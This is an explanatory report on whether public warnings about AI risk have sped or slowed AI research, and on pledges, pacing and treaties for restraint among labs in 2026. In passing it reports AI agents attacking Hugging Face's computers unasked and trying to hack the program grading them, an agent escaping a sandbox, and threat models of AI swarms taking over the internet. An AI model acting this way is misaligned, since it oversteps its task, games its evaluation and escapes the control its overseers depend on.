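# Would silence about AI risk slow AI research, and can voluntary restraint hold?

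## The question, the competitors and the terms

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance. They also disagree about whether AI research would go faster or slower if people stopped warning about its dangers in public, whether competing companies and states can slow down voluntarily, and what would keep such restraint from collapsing. Restraint became a practical question in September 2026, when the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

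### Two kinds of silence

Risk talk means public discussion of the dangers of AI, including warnings, open letters, resignations and books. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* gives typical examples from 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Silence about risk would mean people with such views kept them private.

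Withholding, by contrast, means keeping a technical result or method unpublished. A company may withhold a training recipe, or a technique that gets more out of the same chips, for purely commercial reasons. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic called such techniques "compute multipliers" and described its own as an advantage that rivals would find hard to copy.

A company can be silent about its methods without being silent about risk, and vice versa. Anthropic treats its methods as a competitive advantage, yet its stock-market prospectus included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Another company could put a whole model online for anyone to download and never mention danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026),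 writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that publishing a safety technique lets other companies adopt it, while publishing analyses of risk helps the public oversee the industry. A company that withholds its methods may therefore be withholding safety techniques as well as techniques that make models stronger.

### Models, compute and self-improvement

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts text. Training requires compute, meaning the chips and computing time that companies use to train, test and run models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their day, and frontier companies are the ones that train them.

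Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of building their successors. A model helps engineers write code and run experiments, the engineers produce a better model, and the better model helps them more. Writers apply the term to different points along this path. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses it for a process that has already started across the industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, a point that Anthropic said it had not reached. "Full recursive self-improvement" is the clearer name for that end point.

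Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The company also gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the trend is more informative than the number. People still chose most of the goals. If machines took over that work too, the company expects that the pace of progress would depend on how much compute was available and how efficiently the systems used it.

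### The competitors

The leading US developers in December 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia has a stake in the race as a supplier, since it designs the chips that much of the industry relies on. The developers stand to gain a great deal of money by being first. In September 2026, according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion.

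A technical lead may also compound. In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic said that each new compute multiplier adds to the effect of earlier ones, and that it expected Claude to eventually find such multipliers on its own. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more than a trailing one to move its rivals towards safer practices, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

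The main Chinese competitors make open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The investor Tunguz named three of them in July 2026: Moonshot, which had just released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters; Alibaba, which had previewed a model with 2.4 trillion; and DeepSeek, which was about to bring its V4 out of preview. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's capability index. A company that releases weights gives up some control, since it cannot recall the copies. But if its model is the best available, it can attract many developers who build their own products on it.

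The companies have governments behind them, above all those of the United States and China. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay from November 2026, describes the most capable systems as something countries increasingly regard as vital to their security. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in remarks reported by Axios that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A Chinese official who reasoned the same way would draw the same conclusion about an American lead.

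### The dangers people warn of

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Alignment is the research field that tries to make models reliably do what their developers intend. A case from 2026 shows a mild form of the problem. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack those computers, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over much of the internet.

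Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, and the usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, starting from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), international experts have warned that models are getting better at tasks such as designing pathogens, so a would-be attacker needs less expertise.

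Military use covers what states do with AI in weapons, intelligence and command. People worry that machines will make decisions faster than officers can review them, and that one state will gain an overwhelming advantage. Military use fits awkwardly into the usual lists of AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert survey of general-purpose AI, has no chapter on it. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, summarises the report's categories as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. One reason for the poor fit is that governments tend to see a rival's military AI as a danger and their own as protection. OpenAI lists stronger national security among AI's benefits.

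### The ladder of restraint

Promises of restraint differ in whom they bind and how easily a party can get out of them, and they can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

| Form of restraint | Whom it binds | How a party gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Nobody | It changes its mind |
| Company policy | One company | It rewrites the policy |
| Joint pledge | The signatories, by reputation only | It breaks its word and takes the criticism |
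| Law | Every company within the law's reach | It breaks the law and risks a penalty, or lobbies for repeal |
| Treaty with inspection | The states that join and, through them, their companies | The state withdraws openly, or cheats and risks discovery |

Voluntary restraint means holding back when no law or enforceable contract requires it. It includes statements, policies and joint pledges. A treaty is voluntary for a state deciding whether to join, but compulsory for the companies that the state then regulates.

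OpenAI's proposal of November 30, 2026 is a statement of intent. The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

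On the same day, Anthropic gave an example of company policy. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. It is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research on making later models more capable. Anthropic adopted both measures voluntarily and can drop them.

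OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page joint pledge, on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.) President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. The signatories promised layers of control and auditing, with outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. They did not promise to slow down, and Basu summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

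Individual US states have gone further than the federal government in AI law. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued in September, came from lawmakers who had each led such a law through a state legislature. Amodei has since outlined a possible statute with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

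No treaty with inspections yet limits the pace of AI development. Anthropic mentions the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a model. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies say that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

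A conditional pledge is a promise to hold back only if named others do so too. Anthropic has come close to making one by saying it expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Defection means continuing at full speed while others hold back. Verification means checking with evidence that a party keeps its promise. One way to do this is with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.

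Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This links silence to restraint, because people can hardly coordinate on a worry that each believes is private. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary.

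### Pause and pacing

A pause completely stops some kind of AI development for a time. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve while training and research continue. Amodei favours pacing and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Pausing and pacing raise different practical problems. Anthropic argues that a pause cannot be credible until the parties agree on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Pacing requires some measure of speed, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure for all companies. Anthropic's waiting period avoids the need for such a measure because it is counted in days. A company can also combine the two approaches by stopping one kind of work while the rest continues. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from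 a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Anthropic's waiting period is likewise a pause in one stage of work within a broader policy of pacing.

The report covers silence first, starting with the ways talk about AI risk has sped up research. It then covers restraint, starting with the pressures that keep competitors going even when they would like to slow down and ending with the agreements that might let them do so.

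## How talk of AI risk has sped research up

Talk of AI risk affects the pace of research only if it affects something researchers need: compute, better algorithms (methods for training and running models), skilled colleagues, or money. It helped bring people and money into the field when the field was small, but it has much less effect on what drives progress in 2026.

### What sets the pace

Better algorithms account for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see figures that outsiders cannot. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and some of those models set new records. Because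 this claim covers only most of the models, the strongest ones may have used more.

An outside estimate also shows fast progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so the same result would need about a sixth as much compute a year later. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more data.

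The inputs are less separate than these shares suggest. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still ranks it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some algorithms also help much only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method improves efficiency by only 10% in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A company that couldn't afford large runs would hardly notice the gain.

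Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). In a securities filing of November 10, the company reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) adds that $70.7 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027, and that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

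The recent accelerations in AI progress have technical causes. Talk of risk cannot make a chip faster or a training method work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI systems also now do some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with research probably explained most of the difference. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the estimate.

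What risk talk can change is who works on AI and who pays for it.

### Founders who feared the technology

Anyone who warns that machines could overpower humanity must also argue that somebody can build such machines, perhaps soon. Some readers believe that such machines are possible but ignore the warning. Others believe both, conclude that the outcome depends on who builds the machines first, and hurry to build them. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a 2023 online essay, argues that engineers and investors have both reacted in these ways. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

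Such readers mattered most when few others took AGI seriously. Altman has recalled that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he said he wanted to start an AGI project, and that the idea could ruin a career (Fortune, 2025). The field was so small that one persuasive writer could reach a large share of the people who would later found companies.

The writer people most often credit with speeding up AI research is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to treat superintelligent AI as a serious danger. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that he helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, to their first funder. The introduction supports only a modest claim about his influence, since the funder still had to be convinced and the founders might have found money elsewhere.

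The record for OpenAI is much better, because a lawsuit between its founders made their correspondence public. Within a few lines of an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, Altman went from worrying about AI to proposing a plan for building it. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit on the world's behalf. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email.

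Musk had similar fears about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's concern that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". By 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had the same worry about Musk, and told him that the structure he wanted could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

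These messages were private, so they are better evidence of motive than a press release. But Altman was courting Musk, a rich man who had long warned about AI, and had good reason to describe the project in terms Musk would like. If Altman shared Musk's fear of AI, it moved him to start a laboratory, and even if he didn't, appealing to it helped him win Musk over. Musk told the founders to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

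The mission also helped with hiring. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, though according to the draft, the pay was low compared with what others would offer. OpenAI first offered each member of its founding team $175,000 a year, plus stock in Altman's start-up incubator. One member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he told Musk that the recruits felt fine because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk and Hassabis competed for Sutskever, whom Musk persuaded to leave Google (Fortune, 2023).

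The hiring evidence is weaker than it appears, because recruits may have come for the idealism, the colleagues or the freedom to publish rather than because of talk about risk. The draft announcement mentioned benefiting humanity and spreading the technology widely, but its opening paragraphs did not mention catastrophe. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's openness may also have sped research up, since published methods help every laboratory that reads them.

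Anthropic's founding followed a similar course. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) traces Dario Amodei's concern about superintelligence to an October 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 he was at OpenAI, where he told an interviewer that he feared an "arms race" in which companies neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei and several colleagues later left and founded Anthropic in 2021. People who wanted to prevent a race had added a competitor to it, though Amodei hopes the company will make its rivals safer.

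In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the fuller quotation given by the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman added that Yudkowsky got "many of us interested in AGI" and helped DeepMind get funding when the idea of AGI was far outside respectable opinion. According to The Spectator, Altman also called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

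Some of the tweet's claims are much more reliable than others. Altman is well placed to know what interested him and his colleagues, and the claim about DeepMind fits The Spectator's account. The comparison with "anyone else" is a jab that nobody could measure. Smoking Robot reads the tweet as a counter-attack on a critic who had been blaming people like Altman for humanity's coming end. Altman also gains if the public believes that his critics share responsibility for the race.

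### Would the companies have appeared anyway?

Founders' statements show that talk of AI risk influenced them, but not how much later AI would have advanced without it. Estimating that delay requires asking who would have done the work of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic if those companies had been founded later or not at all.

Large companies were already paying high salaries to the same researchers. Brockman's list of salaries from February 2016 includes $800,000 a year for an engineer at Facebook, $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in stock for a researcher at Google, and an offer of $550,000 from Apple. These companies wanted better products and didn't need an argument about extinction to hire people. Most of OpenAI's early staff would presumably have stayed at or joined one of them, so at first OpenAI redistributed talent more than it added to it.

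Moving talent can still change the pace of research. OpenAI gave Google a rival that aimed openly at AGI, and its offers probably helped raise researchers' pay, which draws more people into a field when it rises. Sutskever told Musk in 2016 that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". If he was right, a laboratory that brought such people together to work towards AGI could have found those ideas sooner than scattered product teams.

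Readers who commented on the *Toxoplasma* essay in 2023 disagreed about whether the warnings had sped up AI research. One thought that OpenAI had sped up capabilities. Another accepted that Yudkowsky might have been important to OpenAI's founding but doubted that OpenAI's work had been pivotal. A third compared blaming the early warnings to blaming Einstein's 1905 paper for Hiroshima, and said that one would first have to think carefully about how history might otherwise have gone. This is sound advice, and it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the warnings did no harm.

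Ho and colleagues' data can be used to estimate how replaceable a leading company is today. Capability at the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and the ten best models at the time of their study were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress. If one leading company had vanished in late 2025 and nothing else had changed, the frontier would have been delayed by a few months at most. This estimate doesn't apply to 2015, when there were far fewer competitors, and it doesn't account for the pressure companies put on each other.

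Advances in AI also make people talk more about its dangers. The *Toxoplasma* essay points out that Yudkowsky had warned of doom for years but got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after large advances in AI. That risk talk and research have grown together since 2022 is therefore poor evidence that the talk drove the research.

Talk of AI risk probably started the race earlier and added competitors to it, by persuading a few well-placed people early on. Even without it, chips and commercial demand would sooner or later have drawn large companies into the same work. Nobody has a method for estimating how many months or years earlier the race started as a result.

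### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think that companies deliberately use talk of risk to speed up the industry. Alexander, a blogger who rejects this view, describes three versions of it. In the first, warnings are hype, meant to suggest that an AI smart enough to kill everyone is also smart enough to run a customer's business. In the second, talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies call their product dangerous so that governments will allow only a few large, well-connected firms to build it.

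Alexander replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also points to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

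This refutes the idea that companies invented the worry. Alexander overstates one detail when he says that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, was not affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak out. The resignation still supports Alexander's argument, because people promoting a company's products do not usually leave the company to do it. Yann LeCun, another of those scientists, says that he is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company, so an AI company can evidently raise money without frightening people.

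Alexander's other main argument is that Amodei was warning about superintelligence in 2013, years before he had a company to promote. This is strong evidence that he is sincere. It is also what one would expect if talk of risk speeds up research by inspiring worried people to found AI companies. Alexander's defence of the founders' honesty therefore also strengthens the case that their fears helped start the race.

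A sincere belief can also be good for business, so the commercial effect needs separate evidence. If danger were a selling point, Anthropic would have emphasized it in its October 2026 share prospectus, which was meant to attract investors. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the filing closely and says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The filing does warn of catastrophic or existential risks, but it lists them among the usual risk factors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about marketing, and the restraint elsewhere in the filing is better evidence.

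Anthropic advertises a reputation for safety, which is different from advertising danger. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Customers and recruits may prefer a company that seems careful, and a company can seem careful only if people believe AI is risky. Warnings about AI risk probably do help Anthropic compete in this way. They don't necessarily speed up the industry as a whole, because a customer Anthropic gains may be one a rival loses.

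The evidence on regulatory capture is harder to interpret. Altman told Musk in May 2015 that their laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the project was under way, because he thought more people would then support it. The timing was tactical, but OpenAI did not yet exist and had no product or market share for regulators to protect.

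In 2026 the leading companies have a lead to protect. Anthropic has made slowing down conditional on its rivals doing the same. A company would set this condition whether it wanted to hobble its rivals or sincerely feared losing to them. It is better to judge a proposed rule by its content than by its proposer's motive. A cap on the most capable models would restrain the leaders first and give followers time to catch up, while expensive licences and audits for every developer would burden small firms most.

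### What silence would change now

Stopping talk of AI risk now would have a different effect from never having started it. Silence in 2010 might have delayed the first investment in DeepMind, and silence in 2015 might have left Sam Altman without a case to put to Elon Musk for founding OpenAI. But neither company would close today if people stopped talking about the danger.

AI funding no longer depends on a few donors worried about risk. In November 2015 Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion because a smaller figure would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Anthropic took in $1 billion every five or six days in the third quarter of 2026. It had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

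Long contracts add pressure to keep going. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year. Even before other costs, that is slightly less than the $70.7 billion in payments due in the twelve months from October 2026. The company therefore needs its revenue to grow, and some agreements may require payment even for capacity it does not use. However, nearly a quarter of the commitments Anthropic reported in early November, $213.8 billion of $895.4 billion, was subject to conditions or rights of termination, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). This gives the company some room to shrink its plans if demand or its own policy changes.

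People also now pursue AI more for commercial reasons and less because of warnings about its risks. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In 2023, a commenter on the *Toxoplasma* essay argued that once AGI became respectable, people would pursue it for profit, power and status whether or not anyone spoke of doom. The figures since then fit that prediction. Public warnings may still inspire an occasional founder or recruit, but the industry now has plenty of other ways to attract people.

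If talk of AI risk still speeds up research, it most likely does so through governments. An official who hears that AI could overpower humanity may decide that it could also overpower a rival state, and spend more on it. But officials also hear about AI's power from many other sources, including companies' product launches and their own intelligence and military staff, so silence about the dangers would remove only some of what they hear.

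## How talk of AI risk has slowed research, or tried to

A warning slows AI research only if somebody with power over the research acts on it. Voters can press legislators for rules, researchers can refuse some kinds of work or resign, investors can ask for better terms, and insurers can decline to cover losses. Executives may become more willing to slow down if they learn that their rivals share their fears. There is plenty of evidence that people react to warnings in these ways, but much less that these reactions have slowed research.

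### Staff, investors and rivals

Staff pressure had its best-known success at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company let the contract lapse. Other contractors took on the work, so the protest did more to change who did the research than to slow it.

Resignations have a similar weakness. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years on pre-training there and at OpenAI, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Losing such a researcher sets a company back, but one with Anthropic's money can hire another, so a resignation matters mainly for the attention it attracts. Resignations may even weaken restraint inside the company. If the most worried people leave, those who remain are less worried on average,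 and fewer of them will object when a manager wants to skip a safety step.

Investors have reacted more clearly to the prospect of restraint than to the dangers. Share prices slipped on the morning of September 14, 2026, after a weekend in which several AI leaders called for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) explains that slower building could reduce demand for chips and construction materials. A long fall would make it harder for companies to raise money and so slow the industry, but this was one morning's dip. Anthropic went ahead with its share prospectus in October.

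Some insurers have begun trying to limit their coverage of AI because they fear lawsuits over faulty AI output, rather than human extinction. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some company policies.

An executive who would like to slow down may keep quiet because no competitor seems willing, and public warnings can correct that impression. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported. Six days later Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, and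 Altman agreed the same day. None of these statements was binding, but executives could now discuss slowing down without being the first to raise it.

### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

The most famous attempt to slow AI research by public appeal began on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, to include "all key actors", and to be imposed by governments if companies could not arrange it quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

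The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, collected 31,810 signatures. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists signatories including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stability AI co-founder Emad Mostaque, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The request was narrower than many people remember. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt all AI research or stop people using products already on the market. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. They agreed, and wrote that "that point is now."

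No leading company paused. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. Google was therefore training a model on a larger scale than GPT-4 during the months when the signatories wanted such training to stop. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but the company kept building on GPT-4. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter and announced it in July.

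Model capability is harder to interpret than compute. No rival released a model that clearly surpassed GPT-4 until early 2024, so a chart of the best public models has a flat stretch after the letter. Google's training run suggests this happened because GPT-4 was well ahead and rivals needed about a year to catch up, not because labs had paused.

The signatories had asked for a pause that included every key competitor, which no single company could bring about. Nobody had a way to check whether a rival had stopped training, or to penalise one that carried on. A company that wanted to comply would have had to stop first and hope that the others followed.

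The letter probably had more effect in politics, where it helped make extinction a respectable subject. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The letter's signatories had made a similar request, that governments track large concentrations of compute. In November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. It is impossible to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just shown millions of people what AI could do, and officials might have acted on that alone.

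Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. While it was in force, it required companies to report large training runs but set no limit on them.

### September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*) and 173 million by September 25 (Johnston, 2026, in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Views overstate readership, since one person can account for several and many people scroll past without reading, but few statements by a single researcher have ever spread so widely.

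Coxon had a good answer to anyone who called his warning a marketing stunt, because he left Anthropic with none of its stock. He had worked there for four months, and employees' shares vest after six. He still held stock in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. He was more measured in his interview with Mills than in his post. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process". He also described "excessive paranoia" within the company about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead.

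Members of Congress responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a bipartisan briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, *Scoop*, September 9, 2026). One House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington had to wake up. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, spoke on a television talk show about legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026) collected these reactions. According to The News International, the post united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which years of hearings had failed to do.

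Calling for action is easier than passing a law, since a bill still has to pass both chambers and then be signed by the president or enacted over a veto. The companies' support also had limits. OpenAI endorsed mandatory national safety requirements that week, and Altman told his staff that the company was willing to slow down. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

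President Trump took the opposite side. On September 10 he said he was not worried that AI would cause human extinction and that the real danger was losing the AI race. On September 13 he said guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", as Stanciuc reported. The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a podcast interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would be slowing down, so Huang had a commercial reason to agree.

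The warnings did not persuade Trump to slow AI research. He insisted on speed, arguing mainly that limits on AI would help China. Two weeks later, though, he endorsed the White House Accord, in which companies promised oversight but no slowdown.

Other people attacked those who had given the warnings. Johnston studied this backlash for the newsletter Model Republic. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash and collected more than 10,000 posts, which he sorted into nine lines of attack. Some accused AI safety advocates of belonging to a "doomer cult" built on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Others tied them to the "woke left" or attacked the evaluator METR. All nine lines of attack predated Coxon's resignation and spiked right after it.

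Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that the AI industry supports. Some had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to left-wing critics who consider the fears to be industry hype. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also campaign on the other side. His evidence shows that industry figures amplified the attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they coordinated them. He searched for accounts that pushed the narrative, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from those accounts. Thousands of people independently disliking a widely read post would probably also cause a sudden spike.

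### Whether the warnings moved opinion

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) attributes the September alarm largely to Coxon's resignation. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which had already given the public a more concrete reason to worry.

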